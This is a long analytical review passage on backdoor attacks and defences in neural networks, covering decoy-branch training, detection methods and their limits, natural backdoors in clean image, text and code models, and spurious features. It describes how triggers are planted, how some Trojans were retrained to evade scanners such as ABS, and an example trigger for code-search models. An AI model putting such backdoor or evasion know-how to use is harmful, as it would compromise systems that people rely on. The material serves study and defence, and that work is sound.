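Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested the preference for easy routes more directly by building one into the network. They added a two-layer branch alongside a standard 16-layer image classifier, running straight from the image to the final classification layer. The network's output was the average of the probabilities from the classifier and the added branch. They trained the whole network on poisoned CIFAR-10 images for five epochs, using five attacks.

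The shallow branch, or decoy, had higher attack success and lower clean accuracy than the main branch during this early training. The researchers mapped the features of 2,500 training images after one epoch with a small-patch Trojan. In the decoy's feature space, most poisoned samples formed a tight cluster, while the clean images were scattered. In the main branch's feature space, clean images of the same class clustered together, and the poisoned samples were spread out, often close to their true classes. The decoy had apparently grouped the images by the trigger, while the main branch had grouped them by what they showed.

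Averaging the probabilities helps to explain why the branches divided the work. Suppose the main branch gives the target class a probability of $p_m$ on a poisoned sample and the decoy gives it $p_d$. With equal weights, the loss pushes up the main branch's target logit in proportion to

$$\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{p_m+p_d}$$

If both probabilities are 0.1, the push is 0.09/0.2 = 0.45. If the decoy then learns the trigger and its probability rises to 0.99, the push on the main branch falls to 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. The decoy has already lowered the loss, so the main branch would reduce it much less by learning the trigger. Some push remains, however, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the division is temporary, since without further measures the main branch eventually learns the trigger too.

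Zhu and colleagues also compared the sizes of the pushes on the two branches. These were almost equal before training, but within six epochs the decoy's was over 20 times larger for the small patch and over 1,000 times larger for some Trojans with true labels. They take this as evidence that the decoy was learning the trigger and the main branch was not. But if the decoy is already confident, the expression above is equally small when $p_m$ is 0.001 and when it is 0.999. A large ratio could therefore mean either that the main branch had learned nothing about the poisoned samples or that it already classified them with near certainty, which is possible when their labels are true. The attack success rates and the clusters are better evidence that only the decoy learned the trigger.

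### Removing the decoy

To turn the effect into a defence, Zhu and colleagues added four terms to the loss. Some reward the two branches for producing different features and predictions. The others keep the decoy on its earlier course and steer each branch away from what the other has learned. After training, the researchers discarded the decoy and tested the main branch alone:

| Trojan | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, added terms | Clean accuracy, ordinary loss | Clean accuracy, added terms |
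|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.91% | 0.00% | 90.77% | 89.83% |
| Blended pattern (Blend) | 98.46% | 0.01% | 90.20% | 89.06% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 92.92% | 1.33% | 88.59% | 88.90% |
| Trigger that varies by image (Dynamic) | 85.86% | 1.06% | 89.78% | 90.01% |
| Faint stripes, true labels (SIG) | 76.80% | 0.00% | 90.88% | 89.42% |

With the ordinary loss, removing the decoy had almost no effect because the main branch had also learned the trigger. The weighting in this version of the network probably contributed. It gave the main branch more weight whenever the decoy was more confident, which made the main branch more likely to learn samples the decoy had already learned.

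With the added terms, the main branch's attack success fell to nearly zero during training, while its clean accuracy rose steadily. The decoy's attack success stayed at 100%, and its clean accuracy fell to about 10%. Zhu and colleagues report that the decoy gradually came to assign every image to the target class. A branch that does this would get the same scores without detecting any trigger, so the decoy's final attack success is not evidence that it still held the shortcut.

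The main branch's 0.00% is also lower than expected for a network that ignores the trigger. This branch misclassified about 10% of clean images. If its errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, about 1% of images from other classes would land in the target class. A score well below that suggests that the branch still detected the trigger and had learned to avoid the target class when the trigger was present. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that the main branch often gave poisoned samples an arbitrary class other than the target, with high confidence. As in the repaired vision transformers, stopping the attack did not always restore the correct class.

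Blocking the more complicated triggers also required a specific decoy design. Decoys with one, two or three layers all kept the small patch and the blended pattern out of the main branch, as did a decoy without the attention mechanism that helps the standard design focus on part of the image. Only the standard design kept out the warping and image-specific triggers. With the other designs, attack success for these triggers in the main branch stayed between 65% and 88%.

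The early training results show that a network learns the trigger through a simple route when one is available. They don't show that ordinary networks contain such a separate route, because the researchers built this one. Another of their comparisons suggests that ordinary networks often don't. They trained a ResNet-18 on the same kind of small-patch data, starting from either random weights or weights pre-trained on clean photographs. The poisoned samples clustered in a fairly isolated region of feature space in the pre-trained network, but were thoroughly mixed with the clean ones in the network trained from scratch. This supports the idea, raised by the language-model studies, that Trojans stay more separate when attackers add them to an already trained network.

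### A Trojan that could not rely on simple features

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, designed a Trojan to avoid simple features. Their trigger makes a photograph look as if it was taken at sunset, and it changes the pixels differently in every image. After ordinary poisoning, however, one network had learned only part of this style, and a plain purplish filter was enough to make it predict the target class, as we would expect from simplicity bias.

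The researchers then trained the networks so that they no longer relied on such cues. In the six networks whose progress they report, attack success stayed high and clean accuracy changed little. In the example they show in detail, fewer neurons responded strongly to the trigger, especially in the early layers, and fewer of those neurons could be used individually to reconstruct a working trigger. The Trojan may have used fewer neurons, or it may have spread over many that each changed too little to count. Cheng and colleagues favour the second explanation.

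The change also made the Trojan harder to detect. ABS, a scanner that raises the activations of individual neurons much as SRI's test does, found five of the nine Trojaned networks before the extra training and none afterwards. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the nine either, but it would probably have missed a trigger covering the whole image anyway.

The complex sunset trigger was harder to disrupt than a simple one. When Cheng and colleagues retrained six of the networks on adversarial examples, the sunset trigger still worked on at least 94% of images. The success rate of a simple colour filter, planted as a separate Trojan for comparison, fell to between 42% and 87% after the same retraining.

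The researchers could suppress only the simple cues that their search found, so others may have remained. But the attack kept working without the obvious colour cue. A shortcut pathway needs strong features to overcome the true class's lead, but those features don't have to be simple. An MIT study tried to measure feature strength formally in 2023. Ordinary training tends to produce simple shortcuts because an easy cue usually lowers the loss soonest. If that cue is unavailable, training can build an equally effective shortcut from more complicated features.

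## When a trigger cannot be told from an ordinary feature: the MIT study, 2023

Before measuring the strength of a trigger, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues at MIT (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a trigger from the other features in a dataset without assuming something about the data or the attack. Many earlier defences treat poisoned samples as outliers, an approach borrowed from a branch of statistics that deals with data in which an adversary has corrupted a small share. The theorems in that field depend on knowing roughly how the clean data are distributed, for example along something like a bell curve, and no comparable description exists for photographs.

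### Hats and tennis balls

The study gives two demonstrations with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, the researchers generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat photographs, leaving the labels unchanged. They trained a network on the altered collection and then added hats to images from other classes. According to the group's blog post, the network most often classified images with hats as "cat". The hat therefore worked as a trigger even though the altered training images were correctly labelled. A similar collection could have arisen without an attack if some owners had photographed their cats in hats.

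In the second demonstration, the researchers did not change the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and most of its images contain a small yellow ball. When they pasted a small yellow circle onto images from other classes, an ordinary network reliably predicted "tennis ball". They mention a similar case from CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to an image makes networks more likely to predict "deer".

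If an honest collector and an attacker could have produced exactly the same dataset, a detector that examines only the dataset must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Examining the trained network doesn't help, because the same data and training procedure produce the same kind of network.

The hats support this argument better than the yellow circle does. They show that a poisoned dataset can look natural, although Khaddaj and colleagues concede that fooling a person would take more careful photo editing. The yellow circle shows that an untouched dataset can produce something that works like a trigger. But a yellow ball is a large part of what makes a photograph belong in the "tennis ball" class. A picture with a yellow ball pasted in arguably contains a tennis ball, so the network's answer is less clearly a mistake than labeling a truck with a hat as a cat.

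If the argument is right, every existing defence must rely on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify several. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Defences that look for clusters rely on poisoned samples lying apart from clean ones in feature space, but an attacker who knows this can design the samples to blend in. Other defences rely on poisoned samples not helping the network classify clean images, an assumption that can fail when those samples are correctly labelled.

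### A theorem about undetectable attacks

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this claim in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They gave the detector the whole training set and the exact probability of every clean image, which no real defender has, but not the attacker's method for producing poisoned samples. If the number of possible images is unlimited, every such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack.

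When the number of possible images is finite, detection with an error rate of $\alpha$ requires a training set of at least

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + \big(\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1\big)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible images and $\beta$ limits how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap. For example, suppose clean images are spread evenly over a million possible pictures, and the attacker draws from a secret list of a thousand of them. Every poisoned picture could also be a clean one, so no single picture reveals the attack. Only repeats can reveal it, because draws from a thousand pictures start repeating much sooner than draws from a million. Here $\beta$ is 0.001, and an error rate of 10% requires at least 40 training images. With the same values, CIFAR-10 would need more than $10^{3697}$ images. It has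 50,000.

A secret list of unrelated pictures would be useless as a trigger, however. The theorem requires the poisoned data to differ from the clean data but does not require the attack to work, so it covers many useless attacks. Pichler and colleagues did construct effective attacks against one family of detectors, using artificial data with two classes, but the attacker had to know which detector to evade. In their example, poisoning about half of 150 points moved the boundary between the classes, yet the detector's statistical test found nothing unusual (p = 0.24). Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in particular settings and, like the MIT group, conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attacker.

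### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which is an assumption about its effect rather than its appearance. They define a feature as any rule that assigns each image a 1 or a 0, such as 1 if the image contains a hat and 0 if it doesn't. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with that feature greatly improves the network's output on other examples that have it.

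To measure this for a feature $\phi$, they consider networks trained on random subsets $S'$ of the training data:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S')\;\big|\;k\text{ examples in }S'\text{ have }\phi,\; z\notin S'\big], \qquad s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Here $z$ is a training image with the feature, and $f(z;S')$ is the network's margin on it, the logit of the labelled class minus the largest other logit. The average $g_\phi(k)$ covers all such images and subsets, and $s_\phi(k)$ is the feature's strength. Leaving $z$ out of the subset ensures that the network hasn't memorised it. If $z$ is a poisoned sample with a false label, the labelled class is the target class, so the margin measures the target's lead over the other classes.

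The following outputs are invented. One feature is a trigger and the other is grass in the background.

| Training examples with the feature | Average output, trigger | Average output, grass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 80 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Between 10 and 20 examples, the trigger's output rises by 0.4 per example and the grass's by 0.02, so the trigger is 20 times as strong. Between 40 and 80, the trigger's output rises by only 0.005 per example and the grass's by 0.01, so the trigger is weaker by this measure, even though the network responds to it more confidently than before.

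*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) uses "strength" differently, to mean the size or visibility of the trigger. The study found that attack success peaks at a finite trigger size, both in a theory of simple classifiers and in experiments with ResNet-18.

The MIT assumption compares strengths at one point on the curve. If $p$ training examples contain the trigger and each random subset contains a share $\alpha$ of the training data, then for some gap $\delta > 0$,

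$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \;\ge\; \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that also appears in $p$ examples. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an effective trigger must take the output from a low value to a high one, so the curve has to be steep somewhere. In the invented example, the output rises by 12.2 over 80 examples, so at least one step must be 0.15 or more. But that step need not be at the point where the method measures strength. With subsets of half the data, the method would measure at about 40 examples, just as the curve flattens.

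### From 100,000 networks to a list of suspects

A defender doesn't know which images contain the trigger, so they can't draw its curve directly. The researchers therefore estimated how much every training image affects every other one. They trained 100,000 small ResNets, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. For each image, they fitted one weight per training example, so that the weights of the examples in a subset add up to approximately the image's margin after training on that subset. They call this set of weights a datamodel.

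The strength of any feature then follows from the weights:

$$s_\phi(\alpha p) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\text{ with }\phi}\big(\bar w_z^{\,\text{with}} - \bar w_z^{\,\text{without}}\big)$$

For each image $z$ with the feature, the formula takes the average weight of the training examples that have the feature and subtracts the average weight of those that don't. It subtracts because the subsets all have the same size, so including one more example with the feature means leaving out one without it. Poisoned samples should have large weights for one another, because each helps the network recognize the trigger in the others. The method looks for the set of images with the greatest strength by this formula.

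The study proves that this set consists of exactly the poisoned samples if the trigger is the strongest feature by a gap of

$$\delta \;>\; 2pC\,\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\varepsilon$ is the largest mean squared error of the datamodels' predictions and $C$ is a constant. This is a demanding condition, because the definition allows any set of images to count as a feature. Take 750 poisoned samples that all support one another equally, and swap one of them for an unrelated clean image. The new set also counts as a feature, and it is only about 0.3% weaker, so the gap can't be larger than that. Khaddaj and colleagues note that in practice one would restrict the definition to valid features, but their search does not.

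The guarantee also doesn't cover the algorithm they used. Finding the best set exactly would take too long and require knowing how many samples the attacker had poisoned. Instead, they started from random sets of ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images, and swapped images in and out until no swap increased the total. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size and gave high scores to images that often ended up in the final sets. They then removed the top 10% of images and trained a new network on the rest.

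### Detection results

The researchers tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four with false labels and four with true ones. The triggers were small marks, either in a fixed position or divided among three places in the image. In attacks 5 and 6, the researchers also altered the poisoned images to make their natural features harder to use.

The table gives two AUCs, each the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one. The first comes from calculating the trigger's strength knowing which images were poisoned, and the second from the search, done without that information. The last column gives the results of inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), an earlier defence that assumes poisoned samples don't help with clean images.

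| Attack | AUC, poison known | AUC, search | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MIT method | Attack success, ISPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False labels, 1.5% poisoned | 0.999 | 0.94 | 87.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2. False labels, 5% | 0.61, later 0.99 | 0.92 | 96.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 3. False labels, 1.5% | 0.98 | 0.74 | 50.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 4. False labels, 5% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 99.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
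| 5. True labels, altered images, 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.93 | 15.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 6. True labels, altered images, 5% | 0.999 | 0.93 | 58.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 7. True labels, 5% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 26.1% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| 8. True labels, 10% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 50.6% | 3.4% | 26.1% |

The MIT method brought attack success below 4% every time. ISPL did slightly better on the first six attacks and much worse on the last two. ISPL lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the MIT method, which discards many clean images. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned and the MIT method removes 10%, at least 85% of the removed images are clean.

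Activation clustering looks for poisoned samples that form a separate cluster in the last hidden layer. It changed attack success by less than one point on each of the four false-label attacks. Evidently, a Trojan can work well even when its poisoned samples don't form a cluster this method can find.

The assumption failed for attack 2, where the AUC was 0.61. The trigger worked on 96.4% of images, but its measured strength was close to zero because even half of the 2,500 poisoned samples were more than enough to teach it, so the curve had flattened, as in the invented example. When the researchers used 30% of the training data instead of half, the AUC rose to 0.99. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender could try several subset sizes but, without that knowledge, could not check which one to trust.

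Khaddaj and colleagues take the high values in the first column as evidence that the trigger was the strongest feature in the other seven cases. But this calculation starts from the poisoned samples and shows only that they depend on one another more than clean images depend on them. It doesn't compare the trigger with natural features. The search comes closer to making that comparison, because it would select other samples if a natural feature were stronger. Its AUC was lower than the first column's for every attack, and for attack 3 it was 0.74 instead of 0.98. Either the search found other strong features or it stopped before reaching the best set.

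### A weaker trigger that still works

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some other feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to look for the attacker's instead. This doesn't help a defender much. Suppose an attacker's sticker makes a network classify 60% of images as trucks, while a yellow ball makes it classify 95% as tennis balls. A defence that removes the strongest feature discards the photographs of tennis balls, so the network can no longer recognise tennis balls, and the sticker still works. The yellow ball also can't replace the sticker, because the attacker wants images classified as trucks.

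A stronger feature isn't necessarily a better trigger. The study's example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, because a few photographs quickly improve accuracy on that breed. A shortcut pathway has to outweigh the other features in an image, but this improvement doesn't show whether the dog's features would outweigh a truck's in the same picture. A poisoned sample's margin reflects how the trigger competes with the true class only when the label is false. With a true label, the trigger and the rest of the image support the same answer.

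In the experiments, strength did not reliably predict attack success. In attack 5, the poisoned samples were almost perfectly distinguishable by their effect on one another, but the trigger worked on only 15.7% of images. In attack 2, the initial strength was near zero, yet the trigger worked almost every time.

The assumption is also awkward when a dataset contains several triggers, since only one can be the strongest. Alex and colleagues planted seven attacks in CIFAR-10 at once, each with a different target class, and the network learned all of them reasonably well. A trigger's strength also depends partly on what else is in the dataset. In a road-sign network, a single-pixel trigger failed when it was the only attack but worked more than 90% of the time alongside the other attacks, including a patch in the same corner. Alex and colleagues suspect that the patch taught the network to attend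 to that corner.

Alex and colleagues also reply to the MIT study, objecting that networks do not always learn triggers faster than ordinary features. This objection only partly applies, because the MIT definition concerns how many examples a network needs to learn a feature, not how early in training it learns it.

### Cheaper ways to trace a trigger

Few defenders could train 100,000 networks, and the MIT group's blog post suggests estimating the weights with TRAK, which requires less computation. In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested TRAK and a similar method, EK-FAC, by starting from one test image that an attack had caused a network to misclassify and looking for the training images responsible. For a small-patch Trojan on CIFAR-10, TRAK had an AUC of 0.60, and only 1.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned. EK-FAC had an AUC of 0.87, but only 2.8% of the images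 it flagged were poisoned. These tests did not include the MIT search, but they suggest that such estimates would be poor inputs for it.

Their own method changes the fooled test image and its label, then flags training images whose estimated influence drops sharply. Removing those images and retraining brought attack success below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset. Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable. Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, it left attack success at 100%, whereas starting from the fooled test image reduced it to 0%. The researchers explain that poisoned samples depend on one another less than the fooled image depends on all of them together. The MIT search relies on poisoned samples depending on one another, but Witches' Brew targets one particular test image, so its samples need not share a trigger.

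Multiple triggers also cause problems in language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence estimates identified poisoned examples well when there was one trigger, but much less accurately as the number grew. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the examples worked better.

### Shortcuts without an attacker

Because a trigger can be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature, a shortcut is not by itself evidence that someone tampered with a network. The conditions for a shortcut pathway concern activations and logits, and these would be the same in a network trained on cats in hats whether an attacker or an honest collector supplied the photographs. A strong feature that forces a class shows only that someone could manipulate the network. Evidence of tampering has to come from elsewhere, such as records of how people collected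 the data or a comparison with data the defender trusts.

Attackers create spurious correlations deliberately, as Steinmann and colleagues note, but ordinary sampling can create them too. Reese and colleagues suggest that clean networks with more of these natural weaknesses may cause more false alarms. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all defences had been tested only on Trojaned networks, so many studies had no false-alarm rate for clean networks and could not have noticed such an effect.

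The origin of a shortcut still matters for repair. A network loses nothing useful if it stops responding to an attacker's sticker, but it may need the yellow ball to recognise tennis balls. Natural triggers can also keep working after the network is replaced, since *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) and Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, both found some that work across different network designs.

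## Shortcuts in networks that nobody poisoned

The yellow circle that made an ordinary network predict "tennis ball" looked like a tennis ball, but other researchers have searched ordinary networks for patterns that force a class without resembling it. In 2022, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reported such a search of 56 models downloaded from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. Each model had at least one natural backdoor, a small pattern that forces one class although nobody poisoned the network. In 2024, Tao, Cheng and colleagues published a revised version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, which leaves out the two program-analysis models.

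### How the search worked

Tao and colleagues set four requirements for a backdoor, whether planted or natural. The network must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger must produce the target class, the same trigger must work on most inputs, and a person looking at the altered input must still see the original class.

A search program can't show every candidate to a person, so the researchers replaced the last requirement with a limit on how much the trigger may change the image. They took the limit from planted triggers of the same type, so a natural patch, for example, counts only if it covers no more of the image than a planted patch did.

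The search resembles Neural Cleanse, but it handles the size of the trigger differently. It minimises

$$\ell\big(f(g(x)),\,t\big) + \lambda k\left[\frac{\Phi\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big)}{\beta}\right]^b$$

where $g$ adds the trigger, $\Phi$ measures the distance between the altered image and the original, and $\beta$ is the limit. The function $h$ determines what the distance refers to, such as pixels or features, and $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ are constants, with $b$ greater than 1. If $b$ is 10, a trigger at half the limit receives less than a thousandth of the penalty for one at the limit. The program can therefore use most of its allowance almost freely, whereas Neural Cleanse penalises every pixel the pattern covers.

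Tao and colleagues ran the search for 11 types of image trigger that attackers had already planted in other networks. The table gives the average success rate over 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, using each classifier's best result from the five or six target classes the researchers tried.

| Type of natural trigger | Average success |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95% |
| Faint noise that varies by image | 95.5% |
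| Sunrise style | 89.8% |
| Fixed patch | 88.3% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Patch that changes with the image and moves | 83.6% |
| Reflection | 79.7% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Small marks that vary by image | 57.7% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

The first row fits the definition only loosely, because a person might also answer "aeroplane" if half of a photograph showed one. But the main finding doesn't depend on that row, since fixed patches alone worked on more than 75% of images in each of the 20 classifiers. The search failed most clearly on the warping trigger in the last row. Attackers can plant one that works on nearly every image, but the search found no good natural equivalent, so this kind of trigger may need poisoned training.

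Text classifiers had natural backdoors too. One model that judges the sentiment of film reviews misclassified about 90% of test reviews when the word "tomatoes" was inserted.

Tao and colleagues counted 315 natural backdoors. In the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and the most successful existing scanner found 65. These scanners found only patches, so much of the difference comes from searching for more types of trigger. The total is a little uncertain because it stayed at 315 when the published version dropped two models, although each supposedly had at least one backdoor. It may also cover only the image classifiers.

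The program that found these patterns needed access to the network's weights. Tao and colleagues also tried the method that Sun, Agarwal and Kolter had used to make new triggers for poisoned networks. On a clean ImageNet classifier, the patterns it produced worked only about 2% of the time. A less thorough search can therefore miss a natural backdoor.

### Are natural triggers smaller?

The 2022 version claims that clean networks can be even more vulnerable than Trojaned ones, because natural triggers are smaller and so harder to notice. Its main example is VGG16, a standard image classifier. A natural patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made it assign 93.8% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs to one class. The planted patch shown beside it, in a different network, covers 4.6%. In another pair, the natural and planted triggers each cover 6.0%. The published version repeats the examples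 but drops the general claim from its list of findings.

The claim was weak because the search excluded natural triggers larger than the planted one, which partly guaranteed the result. It also compared a pattern that a program had optimised with one that an attacker had simply chosen. Planted triggers are often larger than they need to be. In the PubFig face classifier, Neural Cleanse recovered a working pattern less than a third the size of the planted square.

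A fairer comparison would use the same search to find the smallest pattern that works for each class, poisoned or not. Neural Cleanse did roughly this in its six main Trojaned networks, and the target class always needed the smallest pattern. On that evidence, planted shortcuts are usually easier to activate than natural ones, at least when the planted trigger is small.

### Why the researchers blame the dataset

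If natural backdoors come from the training data, a trigger found in one network should work in others trained on the same data. Tao and colleagues made four triggers using three CIFAR-10 classifiers of different designs, then tested the triggers on five other classifiers. Most worked on over 70% of images. The weakest, which changed the style of the whole image, worked on about half the images in three of the classifiers.

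Three networks were also each trained on a different random 80% of the data. A patch made for any one worked on at least 80.9% of images when tested on the other two, and all the patches were mostly blue. Changing the training procedure made less difference. Smaller batches, meaning fewer images per weight update, lowered success by around 20%, but the triggers still worked on about half the images or more.

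These results are good evidence that the networks learned something in common. But any two of the random selections shared about four-fifths of their images, so the networks had little opportunity to learn different things. Tao and colleagues suspect that the networks share superficial, spurious features, but triggers would also transfer if the networks shared features that really define the class. One of their results supports this second explanation. A trigger made for a vision transformer visibly contained features of the target class, and it worked on 80.4% of images in the transformer and 72.4% in a ResNet-50. Triggers made for the ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer.

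None of these experiments included a direct test, which would mean removing a suspected link from the training data, retraining the network and checking whether the trigger still worked.

### Skewed words in code models

*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to identifying which part of the data matters. It reports a search for natural triggers in models that find defects in code, retrieve code for a query, summarise code or repair it. The triggers are variable or function names, which a programmer can change without affecting what the code does.

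In defect detection, the triggers changed between 3% and 74% of the answers they were meant to change, depending on the model and the target. In summarisation and repair, they changed at most 23%. Planted triggers, by comparison, worked nearly 100% of the time in all three defect-detection models.

To look for a cause, Chen and colleagues measured how often each token (here, a part of a name) appeared with the target word in the training data. They called a token biased if this share was more than three standard deviations above the average for all tokens. Every trigger they checked contained at least one biased token. For example, the trigger "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" promoted code in searches containing the word "file". Its token "filename" was 6.5 standard deviations above the average.

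They then removed one token at a time from each trigger. With the whole trigger in place, CodeBERT, one of the models, ranked the code on average 31% of the way down the search results. Without "filename", the code dropped to 41%. Removing unbiased tokens generally made much less difference.

This shows that the trigger depends on the biased token. It is weaker evidence that the skew in the data created the backdoor, because the researchers removed the token from the trigger, not from the training data. Biased tokens alone were only slightly better triggers than random tokens, so the combination matters.

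It is also debatable whether these links are spurious. Code with a variable called "filename" is more likely than most code to involve files. The trigger that changed "read" to "write" in summaries contained the token "Write" three times. A model that responds to such names is using real, though unreliable, evidence. The harm comes from giving a name too much weight. In one example, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved code with a hard-coded, password-like key from sixth to second place in the results for "Read credentials from file".

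### Do spurious features have their own neurons?

If a network kept spurious features in separate neurons, deleting those neurons would remove the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this on two kinds of picture in which they knew where the spurious feature was. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

The first dataset, Waterbirds, contains birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The second, ISIC, contains photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones, so a patch predicts "benign". For testing, the researchers inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt) and two vision transformers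 (ViT-B/16 and DeiT), all pretrained on ImageNet.

For each neuron in the penultimate layer, they made a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected it, and kept only the strongest areas. The neuron's spurious score is the share of those areas that falls on the spurious feature, averaged over $N$ images:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum \mathbf{b}_{ij}\odot\mathbf{m}_j}{\sum \mathbf{b}_{ij}}$$

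Here $\mathbf{b}_{ij}$ marks the strong areas for neuron $i$ on image $j$, and $\mathbf{m}_j$ marks the coloured patch or background. If the strong areas cover 40 pixels and 30 of them lie on the patch, the neuron scores 0.75 for that image.

In the ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons scoring above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch, and those below 0.2 to the lesion. Many neurons in between responded to the patch in some pictures and the lesion in others, so the separation was only partial. Deleting the clearest patch neurons increased the share of malignant lesions with a patch that the network recognised only from 37% to 40%.

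Retraining the last layer on data in which patches no longer predicted the label raised the same figure to 71%. But the average spurious score of the neurons still in use hardly changed, falling from 0.40 to 0.39. The network had evidently learned to combine the neurons differently, but they still carried the patch information. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports a similar result for photographs paired with handwritten digits, where the photograph defined the class. Retraining the last layer raised its measure of how much predictions depend on the photograph from 69.9% to 81.6%. Retraining the final convolutional layer as well raised it only to 85.7%.

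Le and colleagues also looked deeper in the ResNet-18 for weights that responded to the patch. They trained a mask on data that excluded the benign pictures with patches. The mask kept 80% of the weights and switched off the rest. This nearly eliminated the patch's effect, but recognition of malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, because some of the weights that responded to the patch had also helped to identify the disease.

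ViT-B/16 showed no distinct group of spurious neurons. The average score was 0.23 for skin lesions and 0.14 for birds. This may reflect real mixing, but the score is a poor way to compare architectures. A neuron that responded evenly to the whole picture would score the background's share of the picture, and a neuron with a blank heatmap scores 0. The background usually fills much more than 14% of a Waterbirds picture, so the 0.14 average is hard to interpret as a measure of reliance on the background. ViT-B/16 clearly did rely on it, since its accuracy was 87% overall but 65% on the worst combination of bird and background.

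### Planted and ordinary shortcuts compared

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how someone collected the data. The correlation between waterbirds and water is of the first kind, because waterbirds do spend more time near water. The coloured patches are probably of the second kind, since nothing about a benign lesion puts a patch beside it. A planted trigger also comes from how the data were assembled, but it is deliberate. Natural backdoors are harder to classify, because training makes the network sensitive to certain features, but the trigger itself comes from a later search. A shortcut's origin can't be determined from the network alone, since the same data produce the same shortcut whoever supplied them.

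A good planted trigger almost never appears in ordinary images, so tests on clean data miss it. Ordinary spurious features are common. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background. These features also affect accuracy on clean data, so testers can find them by checking unusual combinations such as a waterbird on land. Natural triggers fall in between. The token "filename" occurs in 3.7% of the Python samples that Chen and colleagues examined, but a developer is unlikely to write the whole five-part trigger by accident.

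A network can learn a feature that appears in only a few training images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few correctly labelled images of one class. When the pattern was strong random noise, one to three such images among at least 50,000 were enough to create a measurable link between the pattern and the class. They also describe a face classifier whose training data included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and which became more likely to classify anyone in front of pink as Tony Blair.

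Planted triggers often change more than 90% of predictions. The coloured patch had a much smaller effect in the ResNet-18, lowering recognition of malignant lesions from 57% to 37%. Yet natural triggers can be nearly as strong as planted ones, which seems odd if they rely on the same weak associations as ordinary spurious features.

The explanation is probably that a feature's contribution to a logit is its activation multiplied by its weight. Training sets the weight, but whoever designs the trigger can raise the activation. Suppose a neuron that responds to blue has a weight of 0.2 to some class and an activation of 5 on a typical blue sky. It adds 1 to the class's logit, which rarely changes the prediction. If a search finds a patch that raises the activation to 40, the neuron adds 8, as much as the trigger in the cat example. A natural backdoor can therefore come from a connection that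 does little harm in ordinary photographs.

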